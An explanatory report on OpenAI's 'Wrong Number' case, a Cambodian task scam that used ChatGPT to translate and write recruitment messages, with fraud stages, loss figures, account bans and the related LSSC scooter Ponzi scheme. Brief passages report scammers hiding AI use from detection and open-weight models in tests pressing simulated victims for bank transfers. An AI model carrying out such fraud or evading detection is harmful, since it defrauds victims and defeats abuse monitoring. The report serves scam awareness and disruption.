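# Operation Wrong Number: a task scam from Cambodia that used ChatGPT

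## What a task scam is and how it takes people's money

Operation "Wrong Number" is OpenAI's name for a network of ChatGPT accounts, likely run from Cambodia, that the company banned for their part in a job scam. OpenAI made the case public on June 5, 2025, in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. OpenAI says the operators used ChatGPT to write and translate messages offering high pay for trivial online work, such as liking social media posts, and then pressed recruits to hand over their own money. The name comes from a text the scammers sent to a British mobile number that belonged to an OpenAI investigator.

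The fraud OpenAI described is a task scam, a fake online job that pays small sums for trivial tasks, then demands deposits to unlock larger earnings that do not exist. Typical tasks are liking videos and rating product images, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2024), a consumer protection agency. Victims generally lose both their supposed earnings and the money they paid in, as OpenAI noted in *Task scam* (2025), about an earlier group of accounts that also appeared to be in Cambodia.

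Task scams resemble several older frauds. In an advance-fee job scam, the victim pays before earning anything, usually for training, a certificate or equipment. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (Anagha, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this type from task scams, which give small rewards before demanding money. A romance-baiting scam, also known as "pig butchering", doesn't involve a job. The scammer builds an intimate relationship with the victim by text, then steers them to a fake investment. A Ponzi scheme pays earlier participants out of the deposits of later ones, so a task scam that funds its payouts this way is also a Ponzi scheme.

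Real cases mix these forms. OpenAI's *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025) cites public reports that some of the companies the accounts claimed to represent charged new recruits substantial joining fees and used part of the money to pay existing "employees". This combines an advance fee with a Ponzi scheme inside a task scam. Some researchers classify job scams as a type of pig butchering, because both depend on slowly winning trust before taking money. Loss figures for pig butchering may therefore include losses from fake jobs.

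### From the first message to the last deposit

Much of what outsiders know about the stages comes from *Anansi* (Pitumpe and Rahmati, 2026), in which two researchers at Stony Brook University in New York describe a system that replies to job scammers at scale. They took phone numbers from public reporting sites, mainly the scam tracker of the Better Business Bureau (BBB), a North American non-profit that collects consumer complaints, and Smishtank, a crowdsourced collection of scam texts. For each conversation, the system invented a victim with a name, address and occupation. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, wrote the victim's replies, and a person stepped in when the replies began to sound artificial.

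Between April 14, 2025 and January 31, 2026, the system gathered 29,209 messages from 7,028 phone numbers, and 1,901 of the scammers it contacted wrote back, though they had never texted the researchers' numbers. This suggests that they send messages in bulk, don't track the recipients and treat any answer as a lead.

The first text usually comes from someone posing as a recruiter for a well-known company, most often Target, Amazon or Costco. The sender claims to have found the recipient's résumé on a site like Indeed or LinkedIn and offers perhaps $250 to $500 a day for 60 to 90 minutes of remote work. Much of the wording is reused. After removing names and brands, Pitumpe and Rahmati found one template 600 times. A smaller group of scammers pretend to have texted the wrong person, apologise, start a friendly chat and only later mention work or investments. Security researchers call these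 "wrong number" texts. Despite its name, OpenAI's Operation Wrong Number case began with an open job offer.

When someone answers the job offer, a scammer posing as a human-resources recruiter asks about their background and may send a fake business licence or salary table. The recruiter then gives them a referral code and passes them on to a "trainer" on WhatsApp or Telegram. In the study, 294 conversations moved from text message to Telegram and only 53 to WhatsApp, but this was because WhatsApp's rules stopped the researchers' business account from writing to strangers first, so they often had to ask for another app. The trainer claims to be recording the session, which lasts 30 to 60 minutes, and has the recruit register on a website that imitates a real business.

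The work that follows is usually rating and reviewing products, which made up 67.5% of the jobs. Another 18% involved liking YouTube videos or subscribing to channels, and 14% involved opening app-store pages and sending back screenshots. The YouTube and app-store jobs ran mainly through Telegram, often in groups where hundreds of apparent colleagues also posted screenshots. Pitumpe and Rahmati suspect that most of these colleagues were bots. Scammers frequently offered a first payment of $3 to $15 for these tasks. On the review sites, recruits finish 20 to 40 tasks and see a much larger sum building up on a dashboard.

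When the recruit tries to withdraw that larger sum, the scammers insist on a minimum balance, which requires depositing cryptocurrency first. In other versions, the trainer assigns a "prepay" task and promises to repay the money with a profit within hours. The site's "customer support" provides a cryptocurrency wallet address for the payments. The scammers return small deposits with a profit, then ask for larger ones over weeks or months, from $100 to $300 to $800 and beyond. Finally, they ask for one large payment and disappear, either blaming a technical fault or blocking the recruit.

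Pitumpe and Rahmati ended each conversation once they had a wallet address, so they did not test this last stage by making deposits. But it fits what OpenAI saw in the Wrong Number accounts, where small upfront payments came first, then demands for deposits and a "handling fee". OpenAI calls this sequence the ping, the zing and the sting.

Browsers and antivirus software give recruits little protection because the scam websites contain no malicious code for a scanner to find. The researchers checked 135 of the sites and found that VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of many security companies, had flagged 29.6% of them, and Google Safe Browsing had flagged 15.6%.

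The researchers used the wallet addresses to estimate losses, since anyone can look up payments on the Bitcoin and Ethereum ledgers. They obtained addresses for 354 wallets, which had received about $12.3 million, all but half a million of it through Ethereum. Five of the wallets received roughly half of the money.

This total could be too high or too low. It includes everything the wallets received since they were created, and a ledger does not record whether a sender was a victim. The researchers removed transfers between the wallets in their set, along with same-day outflows of similar size, which look like refunds, but a deposit returned two days later would still count as a loss. Some of the busiest wallets also belong to websites named after bitcoin-mining companies, which sound more like fake investments than fake jobs. These wallets account for around $0.8 million. However, one scammer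 told the researchers that each payment address was valid for only 30 minutes. If this is common practice, the network behind any one website has used many wallets that are missing from the study, which would make the total too low.

The evidence is also geographically narrow. All but 154 of the phone numbers came from the reporting sites, whose users are mostly North American, and the researchers worked only within the United States. The Wrong Number accounts texted British phones and translated chats into Swahili and Kinyarwanda, so applying the researchers' sequence to them is a reasonable inference beyond what the researchers studied.

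### Why the early payouts matter

An illustrative example, with invented payouts and deposits of the size that the Anansi study describes, makes the mechanism easier to see.

| Step | Recruit pays in | Recruit gets back | Running position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | $0 | $10 | $10 up |
| First deposit | $100 | $130 | $40 up |
| Second deposit | $300 | $390 | $130 up |
| Third deposit | $800 | $0 | $670 down |

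The scammers have paid the recruit $130 and received $800, so the recruit has lost $670. The website still shows a growing balance because its owner can change the figure for free.

Before the third deposit, the recruit has tested the unfamiliar company as a careful person would, by risking small sums, and has twice got the money back with 30% on top. The test fails because the scammers choose when to stop paying, and they have no reason to stop before the deposit is large. An honest employer would also have repaid promptly, so the repayments can't show the recruit whether the company is a scam.

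The fictitious balance on the dashboard makes a deposit look worthwhile even to a recruit who thinks the job is probably a fraud. By a rough calculation, if $800 should return as $1,040, the deposit is worth making, on average, whenever the recruit puts the chance of repayment above 77% (800 divided by 1,040). Two successful withdrawals might well give a recruit that much confidence. If the dashboard also shows $1,500 in past earnings that only this deposit will release, the promised sum rises to $2,540 and the break-even chance falls to a little under a third.

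Kati Daffan, an assistant director at the FTC, made a similar point to reporters, saying that most people who lose money to scammers are "behaving pretty rationally" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

Less rational pressures probably add to this. After weeks of training and tasks, people can be reluctant to quit because that means accepting that the effort was wasted, which economists call the sunk-cost effect. Anagha and colleagues looked for this effect in a survey of 91 people recruited through a university, 37 of whom had encountered a suspicious job offer. They found a weak link between sunk costs and paying, and a stronger one between urgency and paying. In their test, all four payments occurred among the 11 encounters that involved time pressure, and none among the other 26. This result is a hint at most, because elsewhere in the study they count 16 payers among the same 37 people,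 and only 12 of the encounters were task scams.

### How much money people report losing

Official complaint figures understate fraud, since most victims never report it. They also tend to count task scams together with other job scams. In the United States, reported losses to job and employment-agency scams rose from $90 million in 2020 to $501 million in 2024, according to the FTC. The 2024 losses were about 4% of all fraud losses reported to the agency that year, based on the FTC's 2026 figures. The FTC's count of job-scam reports nearly tripled over the same period, to more than 105,000.

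The rise continued in 2025, when first-half reports were 19% higher than a year earlier and losses came to almost $300 million, according to Merritt (2025), in *FTC data confirms job offer text scams are 4 times more common*. In the last quarter, the FTC recorded 25,002 reports and $150.4 million in losses, with a median loss of $2,000, according to KJRH's *Job recruitment scams could cost job seekers thousands of dollars*. Those figures cover business opportunities as well as jobs, so they are not directly comparable with the first-half figures. For job scams alone, SmartAsset's *Where job scams happen most* (2026) shows that FTC reports rose in every state from 2024 to 2025.

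The FTC's best-known figures on task scams are older and come from *Paying to get paid* (2024). FTC staff read a random sample of 500 job-scam reports and estimated from it that about 20,000 people had reported task scams in the first half of 2024, compared with 5,000 in all of 2023. People lost $41 million in cryptocurrency to job scams in that half-year. That figure is still widely cited, but it now mainly shows how early the growth began.

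Most other American counts also show employment scams increasing. The BBB received 23,234 reports of them in 2025, up from 11,748 the year before, according to the Alabama Political Reporter (2026). The median loss fell to $1,000, but victims of task scams lost considerably more on average. Florida Daily (2026) reported that the FBI received nearly 25,000 complaints about employment scams in 2025 and that losses grew 37%. Reported losses were just over $264 million in 2024, so the 2025 total should be around $360 million. However, the Identity Theft Resource Center, a non-profit that advises victims, received 33% fewer job-scam reports in 2025 than in 2024, though still more than in 2023, according to *Online Job Scams Remain One of the Most Reported Scams*.

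Adding these counts together would count some cases more than once, because the BBB passes complaints to the FTC's database and a victim may well complain to the FBI too. The Anansi study also drew on the BBB's tracker, so its phone numbers and the complaint statistics partly cover the same events.

Figures from outside the United States are less complete. Reports of job scams to Australia's official Scamwatch service rose 102.4% in 2025, and people lost more than 19 million Australian dollars to those that began online, according to HCAMag's *Job and employment scams doubled in 2025*. In Britain, where the Wrong Number text turned up, the closest police figures cover related types of fraud. Police Professional's *Rising cost of investment fraud revealed* (2026) gives 34,673 reports of investment fraud in 2025, with losses of £879.8 million. FStech's *Romance fraud victims lost over £102m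 last year* (2026) cites police figures of 10,784 romance fraud reports and more than £102 million in losses. British task-scam victims could plausibly be counted under investment fraud or another heading, but neither total shows how many of them it includes.

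## What OpenAI found in the accounts, and how they were shut down

The Wrong Number accounts provide a more direct record than complaint statistics because the scammers passed many of their conversations, including the recruits' replies, through ChatGPT.

### Mostly a translation service

Most of the scammers' requests were for translation. The scammers worked in Chinese, while the recruits mainly wrote in English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German or Haitian Creole. According to OpenAI, a scammer typically had ChatGPT translate a recruit's message into Chinese, then translate a Chinese reply into the recruit's language.

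This mix of languages suggests that the scam reached well beyond Britain, since Kinyarwanda is the main language of Rwanda and Haitian Creole is the main language of Haiti. In a shorter web version of the case, OpenAI describes the targets as people in the UK. That description fits the text messages but probably covers only part of the network's work.

ChatGPT wrote the opening text message, which sent people to WhatsApp. From there, the scammers passed them to a "mentor" on Telegram. Some chats also mentioned BonChat, another messaging app. The first messages on these apps do not appear to come from ChatGPT. OpenAI describes them as routine texts that would suit any conversation, so the scammers could probably reuse them and didn't need a translator until recruits started asking questions.

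ChatGPT made a familiar kind of scam easier to run in several languages at once. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that all the scam operations it had banned that year used AI mainly to save effort and reach more people, and mostly added it to existing methods.

The scammers claimed to represent companies in several industries, from stock trading to selling social media likes. Two supposed companies came up repeatedly in the chats, Hyesung Advertising and a scooter-rental company called Lightning Shared Scooter Co. (LSSC). OpenAI established that Chinese-speaking ChatGPT users, likely in Cambodia, were producing messages in these companies' names, but it did not independently verify what the companies were.

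### The ping, the zing and the sting

The "ping", or cold contact, was usually an offer of high pay for very little work, though some messages promised high stock market returns instead. The scammers sent one ChatGPT-written message to eight phone numbers in a group chat. One recipient had none of the other numbers in their contacts, and one person left the group immediately. Pings made up a minority of what the accounts generated, but their share is a poor guide to how many people saw them, since a scammer needs to write an advert only once.

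The pay on offer was a warning sign that anyone could check. The network promised more than $5 for a single TikTok like, but OpenAI's investigators found sellers on online marketplaces charging less than $10 for 1,000 likes, or under one cent each. The network was therefore offering more than 500 times the market price. Bulk likes may well come from fake accounts, and an advertiser might pay more for likes from real people, but is unlikely to pay 500 times as much. A business that paid these wages would need a source of money other than selling likes.

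The "zing" is the attempt to stir up enthusiasm. In the translated chats, the scammers mixed practical details about the tasks with encouraging messages about earnings and bonuses. They also urged some recruits to bring in new members, sometimes by hosting dinners. In at least one case, a user had ChatGPT write an entire conversation in which several invented people discussed how much they had earned, which OpenAI thinks was meant to excite the real participants. This record supports a suspicion reported in the Anansi study that most of the "colleagues" in scammers' Telegram groups were fake.

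In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI widened the definition of the zing to generating any strong emotion, including romantic attraction and fear of an unpaid bill. A single message can contain both ping and zing, and OpenAI gave the Wrong Number text as an example because its promise of implausible pay was already meant to excite the recipient.

In the "sting", the scammers took recruits' money. Some recruits had to pay a deposit of up to several hundred dollars soon after joining. Others had to buy cryptocurrency and transfer it to a "merchant", with a promise of reimbursement, or pay a "handling fee" to have their investments processed. In one Telegram message, the scammers told a recruit to buy £20 worth of cryptocurrency and send it to a merchant they did not name.

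A £20 request looks like the small opening deposits in the Anansi study, though OpenAI does not report whether anyone got the money back. The larger deposits suggest that the network sometimes asked for large sums sooner than the scammers in that study, who built up to them slowly.

### What the records can prove

The evidence is strongest on what the scammers said. OpenAI had the prompts and the answers, and it could tie them to messages that reached real phones because one of its investigators had received a text the accounts had produced. It also published screenshots of a WhatsApp follow-up and a Telegram message.

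The records are much weaker evidence about money, because payments took place outside ChatGPT. OpenAI gives no number of accounts, victims or losses, and says its limited visibility makes the network's true reach hard to quantify. The best sign that people paid is that some "employees" demanded refunds in the translated conversations. Reports from outside ChatGPT also described losses, but neither source shows how many people paid.

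OpenAI also saw people it believed were genuine users defending the companies on social media. This suggests that real people were involved, but it is poor evidence that the companies were honest, because early payouts are meant to win recruits' trust.

The location is an inference too. OpenAI says the operation "likely" originated in Cambodia and appeared highly centralised, but does not explain how it reached either conclusion. Companies often withhold such details to avoid teaching offenders how to hide. Outsiders then have to trust the conclusions or look for independent confirmation.

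Even a total taken from the scammers' own chats would not be a reliable measure of losses, because workers who report to a supervisor may well inflate their results. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on another Cambodian network whose inputs suggested that it was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

### The bans and the action with Meta

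OpenAI's investigators themselves used AI translation tools to read conversations in at least seven languages, and they credit these tools with letting them act swiftly. OpenAI does not say whether the text its investigator received started the inquiry or only contributed to it. It also does not date the bans, although its June report covers roughly the preceding three months.

The bans took away the ChatGPT accounts the scammers used for translation. OpenAI had no control over their phone numbers, their WhatsApp and Telegram accounts or the wallets that received the money, so the bans did not affect those.

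In August 2025, WhatsApp's owner, Meta, announced a wider action in *New WhatsApp Tools and Tips to Beat Messaging Scams* (2025). Meta said that it, WhatsApp and OpenAI had disrupted scam attempts it had linked to a scam centre in Cambodia. Meta did not use the name Wrong Number, but its description closely matches OpenAI's.

| | OpenAI, June 2025 | Meta, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Likely Cambodia | A scam centre in Cambodia |
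| First contact | ChatGPT-written text leading to WhatsApp | ChatGPT-written text leading to WhatsApp |
| Next step | A "mentor" on Telegram | Telegram |
| Task | Liking social media posts, including on TikTok | Liking TikTok videos |
| Other offers | Scooter rentals, stock trading | A rent-a-scooter pyramid scheme, cryptocurrency investments |
| Demand for money | Deposits, fees, cryptocurrency purchases | A deposit into a cryptocurrency account |

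Meta also introduced its account of the messages with the words "As OpenAI reported". This and the unusual detail of the scooters make it very likely that both companies were describing the same network. Meta attributed the activity to a scam centre, while OpenAI attributed it only to a country. Meta did not say how it made that link, and its statement is not fully independent confirmation because it relied on OpenAI for part of the story.

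According to Meta, the companies worked together because scammers often move a target through many services, from text message to chat app to payment platform, so that each company sees only a small part of the fraud. This also helps explain the gaps in OpenAI's evidence.

In the same announcement, Meta said WhatsApp had banned more than 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in general in the first half of 2025. It gave no figure for the Cambodian operation. Some coverage confused these bans with the Cambodian case. Constantinescu (2025), in *WhatsApp Shuts Down 6.8 Million Scam Accounts Linked to Worldwide Fraud Networks*, described the accounts as operating predominantly out of Cambodia and the takedown as part of the joint effort with OpenAI. Meta's statement supports neither claim. The 6.8 million also includes accounts that Meta said it had caught before the scam centres could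 use them, so it is not a count of active scammers.

### Whether bans last

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that large scam centres very often respond to a ban by trying to start again with some changes. Its clearest example was another operation, likely from Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write text messages and sent them in bulk to American phone numbers. An OpenAI investigator again received one of the messages. OpenAI called the case similar to Wrong Number but did not say that the same people were behind it.

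The texts invited people to WhatsApp groups whose names resembled that of a legitimate investment firm. Anyone who joined soon saw about half a dozen accounts discussing investments. One posed as an expert, and the others played investors with varying amounts of experience and confidence. The scammers had written every part in Chinese and used ChatGPT to translate the whole conversation in a single block. Eventually the "expert" would suggest that the newcomer invest too.

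WhatsApp banned the groups. The scammers then used ChatGPT to write messages claiming that a competitor had falsely reported them, and sent one to the investigator over WhatsApp. They had evidently lost their groups but kept their list of targets and at least one account they could use to contact them. The excuse also gave targets an innocent explanation for a ban they might otherwise have taken as a warning.

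Other scammers tried to make their use of AI harder to spot. Some in Cambodia told ChatGPT to leave out em dashes, the long dashes that many readers had come to see as a sign of AI writing.

Bans are still useful because each one forces scammers to replace accounts and may interrupt conversations before a victim pays. But OpenAI has not shown how long the interruptions last. When it looked back on Wrong Number in February 2026, it did not say whether the operators had returned.

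OpenAI also estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams. According to OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, a newsletter from the month before, the estimate came from Jack Stubbs, one of the company's investigators. The newsletter also put scam checks at around 15 million messages a month. If both sides of the ratio count messages, scammers would be sending ChatGPT at least 5 million messages a month for scams.

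But that calculation is shaky because OpenAI gave no method and described the ratio inconsistently. Its newsletter compared the number of people protecting themselves with the number of attempts at misuse.

The estimate also depends on how much misuse OpenAI can recognise. OpenAI puts translation in a "gray zone", because a scammer and an ordinary user can make the same request. The Wrong Number accounts mostly translated, so similar accounts could easily escape the count, and each one missed would make the ratio look better than it is. The ratio also doesn't measure harm. A person who checks a suspicious text protects one potential victim, while a scammer can send a single ChatGPT-written text to many phones.

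### Will scammers run their own models?

The day after OpenAI published the case, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) predicted in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* that this kind of evidence would not be available for long, because he expected offenders to be running AI models on their own machines by the following year. OpenAI could study the Wrong Number network only because the scammers typed their messages into its service. If someone downloads a model and runs it privately, the developer has no conversations to read and no account to ban.

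In 2026, scammers in Cambodia were still using ChatGPT. In February, OpenAI reported that it had banned two more networks there. One, which it called "Date Bait", lured Indonesian men with a fake dating agency and then charged them for a series of "tasks". The other, "False Witness", posed as law firms that could recover money people had lost to earlier scams. In July, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) described another network, in or around the Cambodian city of Poipet. Schneier wrote about that case in *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (2026) but did not revisit his prediction.

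These bans show that not all scammers have moved to their own models, but not how many have, because those who moved would no longer appear in OpenAI's records.

In June 2026, the news agency AP reported on two suites of software that scammers used at compounds in Southeast Asia. ChatGPT was the most prominent of the AI models in them, which also included Google's Gemini. AP worked with C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates security issues, which downloaded some of the tools and examined their code. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026) reports that one of the tools, a program for monitoring workers, used more than 20 American, French and Chinese models.

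Schneier's prediction leaves out this arrangement, in which scammers buy software from a company that has already built commercial models into it, instead of opening their own ChatGPT accounts or running their own models. The AI developer may still have records of the requests, but the requests can come through the software company, which makes it harder to tell who is behind them.

OpenAI banned three accounts after AP shared its findings, and OpenAI's investigation of the Poipet network began with a lead from WhatsApp. So OpenAI has sometimes needed outside tips to find scammers even when they used ChatGPT rather than private models.

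Scammers who mainly want translation may have little reason to run their own model. Commercial services readily translate ordinary-looking messages, and a private model needs suitable hardware and someone to maintain it. Scammers who want AI to conduct the whole fraud might choose differently.

Researchers tested this with 19 models in 190 simulated romance scams, according to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026). In 21 runs, the AI emailed a request for a bank transfer with payment details. Only open-source models, which people can download and run themselves, reached that stage. Date Bait similarly used an automated chatbot to flirt with new targets, but handed them to a "mentor" when it was time to press for money.

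## What happened to people who paid: the scooter and advertising companies

OpenAI found the names LSSC and Hyesung in the banned accounts but saw little of what happened to people's money. For LSSC, victims, police, regulators and reporters recorded much of what OpenAI did not see. The fullest account is *How a fake scooter company used AI to defraud African migrants* (Isilow, 2025). Isilow began investigating in June 2025, after three people who had each invested more than $10,000 complained to the news outlet Africa Uncensored. Isilow went undercover as an investor.

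### Renting scooters that did not exist

LSSC claimed to rent out electric scooters in Asian cities. Investors paid for scooters through an app, then opened it every weekday and pressed "run", which supposedly released their scooters to riders. The day's earnings appeared in their balance immediately. According to Isilow, there were no scooters or rentals, and LSSC was a Ponzi scheme.

Isilow does not cite bank records for this, but the promised returns leave few other explanations. The seven tiers cost from $960 to $125,000. BehindMLM's *LSSC Review*, a post on a blog about multi-level marketing, lists the daily payment for each tier, which is always a little over 3% of the deposit. At that rate, investors would recover their stake in about 32 weekdays, and $960 would bring in roughly $7,900 over a year. A company with scooters that profitable could borrow money to build more and would not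 need strangers' savings.

LSSC also paid people to recruit. Isilow reports commissions ranging from 17% on a new investor's $960 deposit to 20% on a $125,000 deposit. BehindMLM reports rates of 15% to 17%, plus 3% and 2% on deposits from the next two levels of recruits.

Commissions used up money that the scheme needed to pay investors. After a recruiter takes 17% of a $960 deposit, the remaining $797 or so covers the new investor's payments for 26 weekdays. Paying that investor for a full year would take the deposits of about nine more people, each expecting the same returns, even if the organisers kept nothing.

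The organisers could delay the collapse by persuading people not to withdraw. Almost every three weeks, LSSC launched a promotion that promised doubled returns on reinvested money. Neema Carter, a financial educator in Atlanta, described the pressure to DeMartino (2025) for the newspaper column *Investment scheme promised profit, but delivered destruction*. LSSC gave Carter an $80,000 bonus towards a car. She sent the company a photo of herself beside a new car at a dealership, but reinvested the whole bonus in the hope of doubling it. Within six months, she had 2,000 investors on her team and, on paper, more than half a million dollars in her account.

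Offices and public events made the company look real. Members held a networking dinner in Kampala, Uganda, in July 2025, and Carter opened an office and invited several chambers of commerce to the ribbon-cutting. An investor in Florida told the Better Business Bureau (2025) that they had doubts at first but were persuaded by offices in Orlando and Dallas, luxury cars and other members' withdrawals. The investor put in $20,000 and could never withdraw anything. *Investors claim they lost big money*, an Action 9 television report from Orlando, describes a later visit to an LSSC office that appeared to be empty except for posters and other materials.

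Most of the recruiting that victims described was between people who knew each other. A BBB official told Action 9 that someone had presented the investment to members of a church, which led to a cluster of victims there. In Minnesota, complaints came particularly from the Oromo community, whose roots are mainly in Ethiopia, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Attorney General Ellison issues warning about fake electric scooter scam* (2025). Many recruiters were victims too. Esther Ashukuru, who lives in Goma in the Democratic Republic of Congo, heard about LSSC from a family friend and persuaded her reluctant husband to invest $10,000 from the sale of their land.

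### Where it fits the task-scam pattern

In this phase, LSSC was a Ponzi scheme, though pressing a button every weekday resembled the trivial work in a task scam. A man in a police uniform promoted LSSC in a video as a way to make money in your free time, and one person who complained to the Better Business Bureau called the payouts "salaries". But task scams usually pay recruits a little before asking for a deposit, whereas LSSC required at least $960 before anyone could earn the daily returns. Pressing the button produced nothing, and the size of the returns depended on the deposit.

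LSSC was also a pyramid scheme, as the BBB called it, because members earned money by recruiting others. It looked even more like a task scam once withdrawals stopped and LSSC demanded another payment to release balances that did not exist.

One account in Isilow's article sounds more like an ordinary task scam from the start. Blessing, a digital worker in Nigeria, said she joined LSSC in January 2024, spent three months on assessments, and then waited another month for her first tasks. The company later blocked her account with $140 in it. But according to BehindMLM, LSSC's main web address was registered in March 2024, two months after she says she joined. She may have encountered an earlier version of LSSC or a different company.

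### One investor's payments

A complaint from Virginia to the Better Business Bureau (2025) gives enough detail to follow the money.

| Date in 2025 | Paid in | Received | Running position |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 16 | $977.00 | | $977.00 down |
| July 3 | | $1,293.13 | $316.13 up |
| July 26 | $811.00 | | $494.87 down |

The investor got back $1,293.13 from the first deposit after 11 weeks, including a 32% profit. That money had probably come from other investors. The investor then paid in again and could not recover the money. The complaint also mentions $3,317 in "cashable profits", but these existed only as a figure in the account. The investor's actual loss was $494.87.

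The Better Business Bureau (BBB) publishes such complaints as victims' accounts, so the payments are not independently confirmed. But other victims describe similar timing. One in New Jersey told the BBB (2025) about several transfers totalling $3,075 between May 5 and July 22. On July 4, the Florida investor who lost $20,000 received the invitation to join.

The Virginia investor's last payment came seven weeks after OpenAI published its report, so losing the ChatGPT accounts had not stopped the scheme. By then, LSSC could rely on members to recruit friends and relatives without cold text messages. Carter said some people still wanted to invest after existing members told them they couldn't withdraw their money.

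### When the withdrawals stopped

Before it collapsed, LSSC gradually made withdrawals harder. Carter said it switched payouts from a relatively stable cryptocurrency to a more volatile one and began requiring permission to withdraw. It sometimes granted permission, which probably kept some investors hopeful.

Ashukuru and her husband withdrew $6,000 in June 2025, then reinvested it when LSSC offered to move them into a higher earning bracket. Their next withdrawal request, about three weeks later, stayed "under review" for a week. A manager who called himself François blamed the problem on fake accounts and robots, and told them to deposit 10% of their investment to verify their account. They paid, and LSSC kept the money and blocked their withdrawals. Ashukuru said her husband then asked her to leave their home.

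A second Florida victim described the same 10% demand to the Better Business Bureau (2025) and said that people had begun losing access to their accounts on July 11. A genuine company could have deducted a verification charge from the balance it was holding. The demand for fresh cryptocurrency makes sense only if the organisers knew the balance was worthless.

In mid-August, François announced that a "Financial Services Bureau" was investigating LSSC and had frozen its funds until March 2027. Isilow could not verify this. François also presented himself as another victim and recommended a new platform called ACE Alliance, which offered a $150 bonus on a $350 deposit and $300 on $600. Carter received a similar message and a flyer for the platform. Telling victims that their money is frozen could discourage them from reporting a theft and keep them interested in ways to recover their losses.

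Maria Moreno, a victim in Salinas, California, said the same leaders were continuing the scam under different names, according to Adams in *Salinas Police Warn of Local Scooter Scam*.

Similar rental schemes kept appearing. BehindMLM's *Orange Cat Energy investment fraud warning from Germany* (2026) reports that Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, warned in April 2026 about a Hong Kong company offering investments in power-bank charging stations. BehindMLM says the scheme used the same button-pressing design, but there is no known link to LSSC.

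### Warnings and reported losses

Canadian securities regulators began issuing warnings about the company two weeks after OpenAI's report. The Alberta Securities Commission added it to its caution list on June 19, 2025 (*Lightning Shared Scooter Co*, 2025). The BC Securities Commission issued a warning on June 23 (*Lightning Shared Scooter Co., Ltd*, 2025), followed by the Financial and Consumer Services Commission of New Brunswick on June 24 (*Caution*, 2025), the Financial and Consumer Affairs Authority of Saskatchewan on June 27 (*Investor Alert*, 2025), and Quebec's Autorité des marchés financiers on July 4 (*Lightning Shared Scooters Co., Ltd*, 2025).

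All five regulators warned that LSSC was not registered with them. This was a serious warning sign for investors, but it did not show how the company made or spent its money. According to Isilow, BaFin also warned in June that LSSC was offering crypto services without authorisation. That month is less certain than the Canadian dates because Isilow misdates Saskatchewan's June warning to July.

The company changed websites, which made the warnings less useful. Quebec's regulator listed eight web addresses, but three victims who gave the BBB an address in August each named one that wasn't on the list. Someone who checked only the website address might therefore have missed the warning, though a search for the company's name would have found it.

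In *Scam Stopper* (2025), published on July 23, Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison warned about pyramid schemes selling fake electric scooters. The description matches LSSC, but Ellison did not name a company. The BBB named LSSC in an August warning, reprinted by County News Online (2025). It said investors had received what looked like a certificate from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investments, but the document had spelling mistakes and an invented number. By August 22, the BBB had counted reports from 20 states and three Canadian provinces, with individual losses ranging from $1,000 to $55,000.

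The best-documented totals are much smaller than some press estimates. Police in Salinas had contacted 45 victims who had lost a combined $250,000, according to KION's *Salinas Police investigating fraudulent scooter scheme* (2025). Action 9 counted at least 70 complaints to the BBB from across North America, with claimed losses of $365,000. Some victims may appear in both counts, so the documented total is between $365,000 and $615,000. The true total is probably higher, because these figures leave out Africa and Europe and many victims never file a complaint. Rukundo Sula, a Ugandan shoe trader who lost $5,000, told Isilow he preferred not to go to the police.

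Isilow puts total losses in the tens of millions of dollars, based on LSSC's investment tiers and the 50,000 registered users claimed on its website. If all 50,000 had bought the cheapest tier, they would have deposited $48 million. This is weak evidence of what people lost, because LSSC may have made up users as well as scooters. BehindMLM also says membership was free, so some real users may never have invested. Payouts would reduce the losses further, while purchases of more expensive tiers would increase them.

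Action 9 said an SEC filing suggested that about $49 million had gone into a trading company that "appears to be connected" to the platform investors used. WSOC's *Investors cry foul, investigators look into scooter company*, a report from a sister station, stated the connection more firmly and said the platform itself had the money. Without better evidence of that connection, the $49 million should not count as LSSC's takings, even though it is close to the estimate based on 50,000 users.

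### The link to the banned accounts

LSSC's name appears in the ChatGPT conversations, which is the most direct evidence that the banned accounts were involved in the scheme. Details from victims also support the link. LSSC used BonChat, an app that OpenAI also mentions and that is much less common than WhatsApp or Telegram. The ChatGPT users encouraged recruits to host dinners, and LSSC members held one in Kampala.

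The languages overlap too. Aziz Hussein, an investor in California, told Isilow that an assistant called Mia posted in English, Swahili and French. OpenAI also saw Swahili, but did not list French among the recruits' main languages. The match with Kinyarwanda is less direct, since Isilow reports victims in Rwanda but doesn't mention any messages in Kinyarwanda.

Together, the name, the app and the dinners make it likely that the people behind the banned accounts worked on this scheme, rather than borrowing LSSC's name for an unrelated fraud. They could have been its organisers or workers hired to handle messages, and the evidence does not show which.

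No court or police force is known to have linked LSSC's organisers to the accounts. In September 2025, DeMartino wrote that nobody had publicly identified a culprit, and that the agent named in the company's Hong Kong filing did not know of his role until reporters contacted him. Police in Arlington County, Virginia, told Isilow they were investigating, but no charges against the organisers appear to have followed in 2026. BehindMLM attributes this type of app to Chinese crime groups in Southeast Asia. That fits OpenAI's description of Chinese-speaking users likely in Cambodia, but BehindMLM offers no evidence about LSSC's own organisers.

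It is unclear whether LSSC used deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated videos of real people. Isilow says it did and cites a clip of former White House press secretary Sean Spicer, but the same article says the clip appears to come from Cameo, a service that lets customers order personalised videos from celebrities. Spicer refers to LSSC as "he", apparently unaware that it is a company. LSSC also used pictures of the footballer Kylian Mbappé to advertise an appearance that never took place, which would not have required AI.

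Hussein suspected that Mia was a bot because she answered very quickly and wrote in three languages without mistakes. This is plausible, but a person using ChatGPT to translate could have written just as fluently. OpenAI's records are firmer evidence that AI was used in messages sent under LSSC's name.

### What is known about Hyesung

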